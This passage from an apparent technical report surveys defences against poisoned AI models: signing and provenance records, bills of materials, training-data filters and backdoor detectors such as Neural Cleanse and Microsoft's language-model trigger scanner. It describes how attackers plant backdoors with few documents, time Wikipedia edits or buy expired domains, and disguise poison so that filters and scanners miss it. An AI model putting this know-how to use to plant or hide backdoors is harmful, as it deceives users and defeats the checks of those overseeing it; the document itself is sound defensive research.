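For the spam filter, such a record could include the hashes of the training script, the configuration file and the dataset. An automatic check could then reject any filter made with unapproved data. It could also flag the insider's change to the data mix in OpenSSF's example, because the configuration file's hash would have changed. But the check can't detect poisoning that was already in the approved dataset, and an attacker who controls the build service can make it write a false record.

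Sigstore has a separate project for producing SLSA records for models on GitHub's and Google's build services. No one appears to have counted how many published models come with such a record.

### Checking quantized copies

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use quantized (compressed) copies. Someone other than the model's developer often makes these copies, and the developer's signature doesn't cover them. Whoever makes a copy can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor. A user could detect the change by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes, but only if the person who made the copy had recorded every input and setting.

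Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for those records in the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained GGUF weights had a complete record. They all left out the build environment, which includes the type of processor and the settings used to compile the compression tool. GGUF has no field for this information, so the files alone could not have provided a complete record. The publishers could have put it on the model's page, but only 19 gave even the version of the compression tool.

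The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files using only the information on the models' pages. They then supplied two missing details: a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe for each tensor. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs, and five of eight on ARM.

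One compiler setting made the results identical on all the machines tested, and it worsened the model's score on a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06 per cent. llama.cpp, whose tools people use to make these files, does not use that setting by default. The problem can therefore probably be fixed for new files with little loss of quality. Even then, a matching hash would show only that nobody tampered with the weights during compression, so a file made from malicious weights would also pass.

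### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models, and SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for models and datasets.

| Record | Main fields | Who fills it in | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | File names, hashes, proof of the signer's identity | The signing program | All of these |
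| SLSA provenance | Builder, instructions, parameters, environment, hashes of dependencies | The build service | The signature and hashes, and whether the builder and inputs are approved |
| CycloneDX bill | Name, version, supplier, licence, datasets, limitations, links | The publisher, or a tool that reads the publisher's page | The format, which fields are empty, whether the licence is acceptable |
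| SPDX 3.0 bill | Similar fields, plus training method, energy use and safety risk; for datasets, how the data was collected and known biases | The publisher, or a tool | The same as for CycloneDX |

A program can detect that the "limitations" field is empty but not that its contents are wrong. The bill of materials also has to be tied to a particular file, or an attacker could attach a good bill to a bad model. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests putting this information inside the signed statement, beside the files' hashes. A false claim would still pass verification, but users would know who had made it.

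Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that collects information from a model's repository, so their results measure how much the tool could extract, not how complete publishers' own bills are.

| Information | Share of bills that included it |
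|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to source code | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates how complete the bills were. Every bill got 20 points for fields such as its own format and serial number, which don't describe the model. The lowest score was 46.6, so even a publisher who had documented almost nothing got nearly half the points. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

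The zero for intended use was probably caused by the tool, since it is unlikely that none of the publishers of 97,940 models had stated what their model was for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. The low figure for datasets is more worrying for security. A company that learns of a poisoned dataset needs to know which of its models used it, and the bill of materials would not show this for about 60 per cent of these models.

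There appears to be no comparable study of bills that publishers issue themselves, or of SPDX bills for models. Some research tools fill in more of the bill automatically. AIBoMGen, for example, records the datasets, software environment and hashes in a signed bill during training. This should make those entries more reliable, but a person still has to write the entries on limitations and intended use.

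## Checking training data for errors and poisoning

A bill of materials can name the dataset behind a model, but someone still has to check the data. Integrity checks show whether the data has changed since someone approved it. Validation checks show whether it has the expected format and statistics. Poisoning filters look for examples that an attacker planted. Many tools do integrity and validation checks well, but a dataset can pass both and still contain many poisoned examples.

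### Versions, schemas and statistics

Integrity checks rely on hashes, as model signing does. DVC, a free tool, stores a hash of each data file in a small text file beside the training code, so each version of the code points to an exact version of the data. lakeFS does a similar job for large cloud stores, letting a team save, compare and restore versions of a whole collection. Hashes can't reveal poison that was in the data from the start, but a team that learns of it later can use the version history to find which models used the bad batch and return to an earlier copy.

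Google's TensorFlow Data Validation calculates statistics such as the share of missing values and the range of each numeric field. It uses these to draft a schema, which describes what each field should contain. It then reports where a new batch departs from the schema or differs too much from earlier data. Teams can use similar comparisons to look for drift after deployment. Users of Great Expectations write the rules themselves, for example that every message must have a label and that the label must be "spam" or "ordinary".

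Such rules catch damaged files, swapped columns and missing labels, which are probably much more common than attacks. They can also catch some attacks. For instance, a rule capping each source at 55 per cent would have flagged the insider's 70-to-30 mix in OpenSSF's example. But an attacker who adds 250 well-formed messages to 10 million changes the share of spam by at most 0.0025 percentage points. Ordinary batches almost certainly vary by more than that, so no workable limit would catch the change.

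### What a hash prevents, and what it costs

Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and hashes can also protect these from attackers who buy expired domains on the lists. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this attack split-view poisoning because the maintainers who list an image and the users who download it see different content. They studied ten such image datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each, often for $60 a year or less.

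That is more than enough to affect a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. They then trained a model on the altered copy and made it misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. In a second test, they made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90 per cent of attempts. They also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them and counted the requests. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

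One proposed defense against split-view poisoning is for dataset maintainers to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image when they list it. The user's download program then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. This stops the attack completely, as long as the maintainers calculated the hash before the attack.

A strict hash check also discards harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original images from the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of those still online. The researchers had searched this dataset for signs of a real attack and found only a domain speculator showing an advertisement. Nearly all of the discarded images would therefore be harmless pictures that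 websites had resized, cropped or saved in another format.

A perceptual hash, which gives similar results for images that look alike, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a real defence.

Hashes also help only if somebody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published image hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still came without hashes.

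Checking a hash doesn't detect poison that was already in the original copy. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which many language datasets include. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps it permanently, and everyone who downloads that snapshot gets the vandalised text with a correct hash. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to appear in them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, though they accept that bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure.

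They suggested making the snapshot schedule unpredictable, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that editors would catch 90 per cent of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50 per cent within five minutes. Neither measure would work for Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used to train language models, because it has no editors and no trusted original to compare with.

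### How few documents an attacker needs

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger datasets would be safer, because the attacker would have to write more. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model's main training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with different amounts of clean data.

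One hundred poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

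The study undermines the idea that a company can dilute poison by collecting more data, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that more training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging code in certain projects, might need more examples. The largest model tested was also small compared with today's leading ones.

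Checking a random sample of the data can easily miss planted documents. Suppose a company has 10 million documents, 250 of them planted, and its staff read 10,000 chosen at random. Each planted document has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that none of the 250 is in it is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78 per cent, so the staff have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing even one, and they would still have to recognise it. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, they would have to read about 119,000 documents, which would take nearly 2,000 hours at a minute each.

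Reading a random sample of 10,000 documents is still a good way to find common faults, since an error in 1 per cent of the collection would turn up about 100 times. The chance of finding a fixed number of poisoned documents this way falls as the collection grows. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents and having 38.7 billion left after basic filtering. If 250 of those were planted, only about one in 15,000 such samples would include any of them.

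### Spectral signatures

A poisoning filter has to find the planted examples when the trigger is unknown. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed training a model on the suspect data and examining how it represents each example internally. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it chooses a label. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The model learns that the mark strongly indicates a bird, so it gives the mark a lot of weight in the representation. The representations of the planted planes should then differ from those of real birds, even if the mark is hard to see in the pictures.

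The filter works through each label separately:

1. It calculates the representation R(xᵢ) of every example with that label, and their average, R̄.
2. It finds v, the direction in which the representations vary most around the average. In mathematical terms, v is the top singular vector of the centred representations.
3. It gives each example an outlier score, τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², which is the square of its distance from the average along v.
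4. It removes the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of planted examples that the defender expects.

The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data. As a simplified example, suppose nine real birds lie at 0 along v and one planted plane lies at 10. The average is 1, so each bird scores 1 and the plane scores 81.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 planted images to one label. In their 16 main tests, the filter removed every planted image nine times, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the backdoor trigger worked hardly more often than it did on a model trained on clean data.

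The filter also removes a lot of harmless data, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. A defender who expects up to 500 planted images removes 750 from each of the ten labels, or 7,500 in all. At least 7,000 of these are harmless, which is 14 per cent of the genuine images. The models' accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same, but a team with little data might see accuracy fall.

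The defender therefore needs a reasonable upper limit on the number of planted examples. The planted group also has to be far enough from the genuine one. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the genuine and planted examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the planted share of the label. Because ε is on the bottom of the fraction, rarer poison has to stand out more:

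| Planted share | Distance between averages that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 0.0025% (250 in 10 million) | 490σ |

The filter may still work at shorter distances, because the formula gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. But the guarantee is of little use for the numbers in Souly and colleagues' study. Web text also has no labels, so applying the filter to it would require another way to group the documents.

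### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea. A poisoned model labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger sticker as speed-limit signs, but for different reasons. That difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers the model's last hidden layer produces. The researchers made the method available to anyone through the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

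The tool trains a model on the suspect data, records each example's activations and groups them by label. It reduces each example's activations to about ten numbers, then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split each label's examples into two clusters. K-means produces two clusters even when none of the data is poisoned, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them contains poisoned examples.

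The most reliable way in the researchers' tests was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples in that cluster. The defender then calculates a score:

score = l / p

Here l is the number of examples that the new model classifies under their original label, and p is the number it classifies under the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests poison. For example, the researchers planted pictures of handwritten nines among the zeros and labelled them as zeros. The new model, which had not trained on them, mostly classified them as nines, and the cluster scored 0.01. A cluster from a clean set of zeros scored 15.18.

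Comparing the sizes of the two clusters is quicker because it needs no second model. Clean examples tend to split fairly evenly, while planted ones form a smaller cluster. But size alone could not have distinguished one clean set of handwritten digits, which split 30 to 70, from a set of road signs that was 30 per cent poisoned and split 29 to 71.

Chen and colleagues reported accuracy of nearly 100 per cent on handwritten digits and 100 per cent on road signs and film reviews. In the film-review test, they added a signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The tool put 479 reviews in one cluster and 4,798 in the other. The signature was among the most prominent words in the smaller cluster, so a person could have confirmed the attack in minutes.

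In all these tests, 10 to 33 per cent of the examples with the targeted label were planted. The method assumes that planted examples are a minority of their label and that the model still represents them similarly to the class they came from. If only 250 of 10 million examples were planted, k-means would probably split the data by some natural difference, such as message length, and leave the planted examples mixed in with the rest.

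### Attacks that the two filters miss

Both filters depend on planted examples differing from genuine ones, and an attacker can try to reduce the difference. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests of spectral signatures on 800 images, of which 100 were planted without the usual wrong labels or visible triggers. The researchers told the filter which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 images. In most tests it found none of the planted images, and at best it found almost half. The planted images' representations were hardly separate from those of the genuine images.

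Subtle triggers cause a similar problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that one clustering-based filter could not separate planted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones when the trigger was a single pixel. Tran and colleagues used single-pixel triggers in some of their own attacks and still removed most of the planted images, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the attack and the filter.

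Removing most of the poisoned data may not stop an attack. In a test on recordings of spoken commands, reported in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), spectral signatures removed 70 per cent of the planted recordings and 43 per cent of the harmless ones, but the attack still succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time. Activation clustering removed only 4 per cent of the planted recordings and 24 per cent of the harmless ones, and the attack succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time. Using neither filter would have been better in this test, because both discarded harmless recordings and left the backdoor working.

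*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested both filters, along with several others, on poisoned fine-tuning data for language models. It concluded that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data. In some tests the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to achieve, which is more than a real defender would normally know.

### Filters on language-model data

A common filter for text uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. Garbled text has high perplexity, so the filter discards the passages with the highest scores. This can catch crude poison, but an attacker can have a language model write the planted text, which often has lower perplexity than human writing. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the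 harmless ones, so a filter that discards high scores would remove harmless answers first.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports on an attack against models that write out their reasoning. A filtering threshold strict enough to catch 15 per cent of the poisoned examples also removed 18 per cent of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than discarding examples at random.

Other filters use loss, a measure of how badly the model being trained predicts an example. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated 48 per cent of the poisoned examples, again about as many as random removal would.

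*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested filters on poisoned training data for three tasks, with each filter set to flag at most 5 per cent of the clean examples. The perplexity filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples on one task and none on the other two. The loss filter also did badly. On two tasks, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones, so a filter that flagged low losses instead would have caught nearly all of them. But a defender would have to know in advance whether to flag high or low losses, and a lot of ordinary, well-written text also has a low loss.

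Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied companies that fine-tune models on conversations contributed by the public. Their attacker contributes examples that make the finished model more likely to reveal other people's questions. With 50 such examples, the share of questions the attacker could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent. Furukawa and Oprea also tried several existing filters on a set with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poison. Each poisoned example was a plausible request followed by a plausible question, so there was no strange wording or wrong label for a filter to detect.

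The filters that companies apply to web pages serve a different purpose, which is to remove spam, repetition, text in the wrong language and poor writing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a test with text planted in the comments of web pages. Of the pages with such comments, 28.8 per cent passed rules on features such as length and repetition. Similar rules in the Olmo 3 pipeline kept a comparable share of ordinary pages, 24 per cent. The later filters for language and quality let through 40.4 and 47.1 per cent, respectively. If each percentage applies to the pages left by the stage before, about 5 per cent of the planted pages passed all three stages, which might be enough for an attacker who can post thousands of comments.

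*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares how three published sets of poisoned data and their clean counterparts fare in several web-filtering pipelines. The shares of poisoned and clean text that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases more of the poisoned set survived. The researchers also tested material from Poison Fountain, a project that offers deliberately faulty text to AI companies' web crawlers. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6 per cent of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. The classifier scores text only on how tidy it is, and Poison Fountain's text is tidy despite its errors.

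Other results are better. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every planted text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts and warn that an attacker could. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that examines how each example would change the model's weights during fine-tuning. Its developers report that it removes poisoned examples effectively and keeps most of the data when there is no attack, whereas clustering filters may flag harmless examples in that case. The approach is promising, but other people need to test it, including with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

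### How accurate a filter would have to be

If an attacker needs a fixed number of documents to get past a filter, the filter helps by forcing the attacker to plant more. If that number is 250, the attacker would have to plant about 294 documents against a filter that caught 15 per cent of them, and 250,000 against one that caught 99.9 per cent.

*AI Integrity* (2026) applies the 99.9 per cent figure to a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. It estimates that the attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the data, assuming 250,000 documents of 1,150 tokens each. At the average of 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues report, the total would be 420 million, or 0.00042 per cent. Both shares are tiny, but writing and placing 250,000 documents unnoticed would be far harder than placing 250. The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would still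 be enough to poison a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the study, which nobody has shown.

None of the filters tested on language-model data came close to catching 99.9 per cent of the poison unless it was undisguised. A stricter threshold would catch more but also discard more clean text, and AI Integrity warns that even fairly good filters will make the finished model less capable.

### What data-quality tools offer against poisoning

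Great Expectations and Deequ check data only against rules that their users write, and nobody can write a rule for a trigger they don't know about. OpenSSF lists both as security tools, but that doesn't mean they detect poison. The tests from 2025 and 2026 measured research filters and web-filtering pipelines, so they provide no detection rate for rule-based tools.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, includes three "hygiene" checks, which look for passwords and keys, personal information, and toxic language. All three are worth running, but they can miss poisoned examples, which need not contain any of these.

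Quality classifiers have the strongest case for also serving as poisoning filters, because researchers have at least tested them on poison. One caught all the poison in Winter Soldier, but another rated the poison above real web pages in Anti-AI in the Wild. A company that sells such a classifier as protection against poisoning should therefore say which attacks it was tested on, whether anyone tried to disguise them, and how much clean data it removed. If poison gets through, the remaining way to find it before release is to search the trained model for a backdoor.

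## Searching trained weights for backdoors

"Model scanning" can mean two different checks. A file scanner, such as a pickle scanner, checks whether loading a model would run harmful code. A backdoor detector checks whether someone has tampered with the behaviour stored in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats poisoned weights as a subtler problem than malware in a model's files.

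A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, so a detector has to find the trigger, or some trace of it in the weights, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

### The smallest change that fools a classifier

Many later detectors build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a method for finding backdoors in image classifiers. Making a model label every picture of a plane, dog or ship as "bird" normally takes a large change to each picture, but a small mark is enough if the model has a backdoor for "bird". For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to all pictures. It then flags any label whose change is abnormally small.

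It describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which is a set of colours, and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask controls how far the pattern replaces the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label t, the tool searches for the pattern and mask that give the lowest value of

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

across a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered picture, and ℓ is an error measure that is low when the prediction is t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The tool adjusts λ, the penalty for size, so that the trigger still sends more than 99 per cent of the images to label t.

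This gives one trigger size per label. To find outliers, the tool calculates an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the trigger sizes from their median. The tool flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median size and its index is above 2.

In an invented example, a model has seven labels with trigger sizes of 12, 52, 58, 60, 63, 70 and 74. The median size is 60. The distances from the median are 48, 8, 2, 0, 3, 10 and 14, and the median distance is 8. The label with the smallest trigger has an index of 48 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 4.0, so the tool flags it. The label with the next smallest trigger has an index of 0.7.

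The outlier test needs a reasonable number of labels. A spam filter has only two, "spam" and "ordinary", so their two values are always the same distance from the median. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the triggers is, and the test can never flag the model.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six image classifiers with backdoors. In the four they built themselves, the backdoors worked at least 97 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by no more than 2.6 percentage points, so a buyer checking accuracy would probably not have noticed them. All six models had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. But there were only five clean models, because two of the infected models came from the same one. A detector that wrongly flagged 45 per cent of clean models would still pass five in a row about one time in 20.

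The tool was less accurate at identifying the label the attacker had chosen. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because the extra labels really were easier to attack than the rest.

A defender can detect a backdoor even if the reconstructed trigger differs from the attacker's. In the four models that the researchers had poisoned themselves, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original white square. In the other two, which came from a different kind of attack, it appeared elsewhere and was about a sixth of the original's size in one model and an eleventh in the other, but it still set off the backdoor.

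Searching all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, and a full search of the largest models could take 17 days. Dropping unpromising labels early cut the 5.2-hour search to 1.3 hours.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the trigger is small. A backdoor that responds to a colour filter over the whole picture would need a large mask, so its label might not stand out. An attacker can also make a trigger work only on certain kinds of picture, which breaks the assumption that one change makes the model give every picture the same label. Wang and colleagues propose extending the method to handle that case.

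### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Neural Cleanse can adjust pixels gradually, but text consists of separate tokens. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 30 billion trillion five-token triggers. A language model can also produce any text, so there is no short list of labels to try.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by prompting the model to output some of its own training data. Language models memorise some of what they train on. A model given only the markers that normally come just before a user's message often writes a message like those in its fine-tuning data. In their tests, models with backdoors reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent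 of the outputs on average.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with those markers under 510 different sampling settings and collects the outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs, keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's members, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. It cuts the candidates into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
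4. It takes the ten best-scoring sequences and compares the model's answers with and without them.

The score in the third step is a loss, and a low value is suspicious:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

L_attn measures attention, which is how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a model with a backdoor, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so L_attn is low. L_ent measures entropy, or how unpredictable the output is, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. It also penalizes sequences that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains when the candidate is present. The other three symbols are weights that set how much each signal counts.

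The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In two versions of Llama, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar, which was part of the real trigger, followed by unrelated words, and it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful replies.

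Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 clean ones, all with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Models | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that gives a fixed hostile reply | 41 | 36 | 87.8% |
| Backdoor that inserts security flaws into code | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
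| Clean | 13 | 0 | 0% |

The overall false negative rate was about 13 per cent. The false positive rate is much less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none in a sample of 13.

The researchers also ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, and found that both did worse than their developers had claimed. On the 12 Phi-4-mini models, for example, the Microsoft scanner detected all 12, while ICLScan detected a third. The comparison with BAIT is less exact. Its rate for the same 12 models is listed as 0.923, which is 12 out of 13, so the count may include a model that the other detectors' rates leave out.

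### How far the Microsoft result extends

All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. This unusual string stands out in leaked text, and an attacker could choose something more ordinary. The trigger also appeared in half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents scattered through a far larger training set. A model fine-tuned on a small dataset with about 1,300 examples containing the trigger seems much more likely to repeat it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted during a model's original training.

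The test relied partly on knowing the backdoor's behaviour, although the paper describes the scanner as needing no such knowledge. The loss weights and final checks differed between models backdoored to give fixed replies and those backdoored to write insecure code. For fixed replies, the scanner gave the model 24 simple questions with different answers and measured whether the candidate trigger made the answers alike. For insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws and flagged the model if the candidate trigger more than doubled their frequency. Someone with an unknown model would have to run both checks, and might still miss a backdoor that, for example, made the model recommend a certain product.

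*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by a topic. The model changed its behaviour when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The researchers, who were proposing an alternative, tested random sampling with a single setting rather than the complete scanner. Their result still suggests that the scanner would recover little useful text when the trigger is an idea rather than a fixed phrase.

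Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues described trying to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, when the defender already knows the harmful behaviour. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

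Microsoft acknowledges several of these limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot examine a model that customers reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer has planted as a fingerprint to identify copies of a model. Nobody has tried it on models that also handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not test this.

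### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest independent tests of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams wrote detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 26 rounds of testing, covering image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, near the end, language models.

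The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, but it gets worse as models grow and needs a set of known clean and poisoned models to learn from. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

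One of the best results came from a round on models that detect malicious PDF files, where one team's detector reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. The detector examined which parts of an input most influenced the model's answer. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. Even with a high ROC-AUC, the number of false alarms depends on the score at which the user rejects a model.

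Detectors did much worse on models unlike those they were tuned on. NIST and its partners took the detectors from three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detectors did well on the December models but poorly on both other sets. Another team's did well on the February models but worse on the earlier ones. Some of a third team's February detectors also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All three rounds involved the same task, so conditions changed fairly little between them. Adapting a detector from images to text took the teams substantial extra work.

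Reese and colleagues report that many detectors still worked when a model's architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to the training settings, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. A company that downloads a model from a stranger usually has no reliable information about any of these, so a score from one TrojAI round is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on that model.

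Clean models also caused false alarms because they had weaknesses of their own. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could use that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". Flagging one is a false positive for tampering, but the detector has still found a real fault.

After finding a backdoor, a defender must decide what to do with the model. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success that a repair removed by the share of ordinary accuracy that it kept. In a round on image classifiers, pruning the weights left the attack working 24 per cent of the time and reduced accuracy on clean images to 71 per cent. A system that corrected the model's internal activations left the attack working 7 per cent of the time and kept accuracy at 96 per cent, but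 its makers had trained it on 288 other classifiers, half of them poisoned. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, since a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete. Microsoft announced its scanner less than two weeks after the date on their report, and its results are better than that judgement would suggest. But Microsoft tested the scanner only on triggers that are fixed strings, and Reese and colleagues were most worried about triggers made of abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

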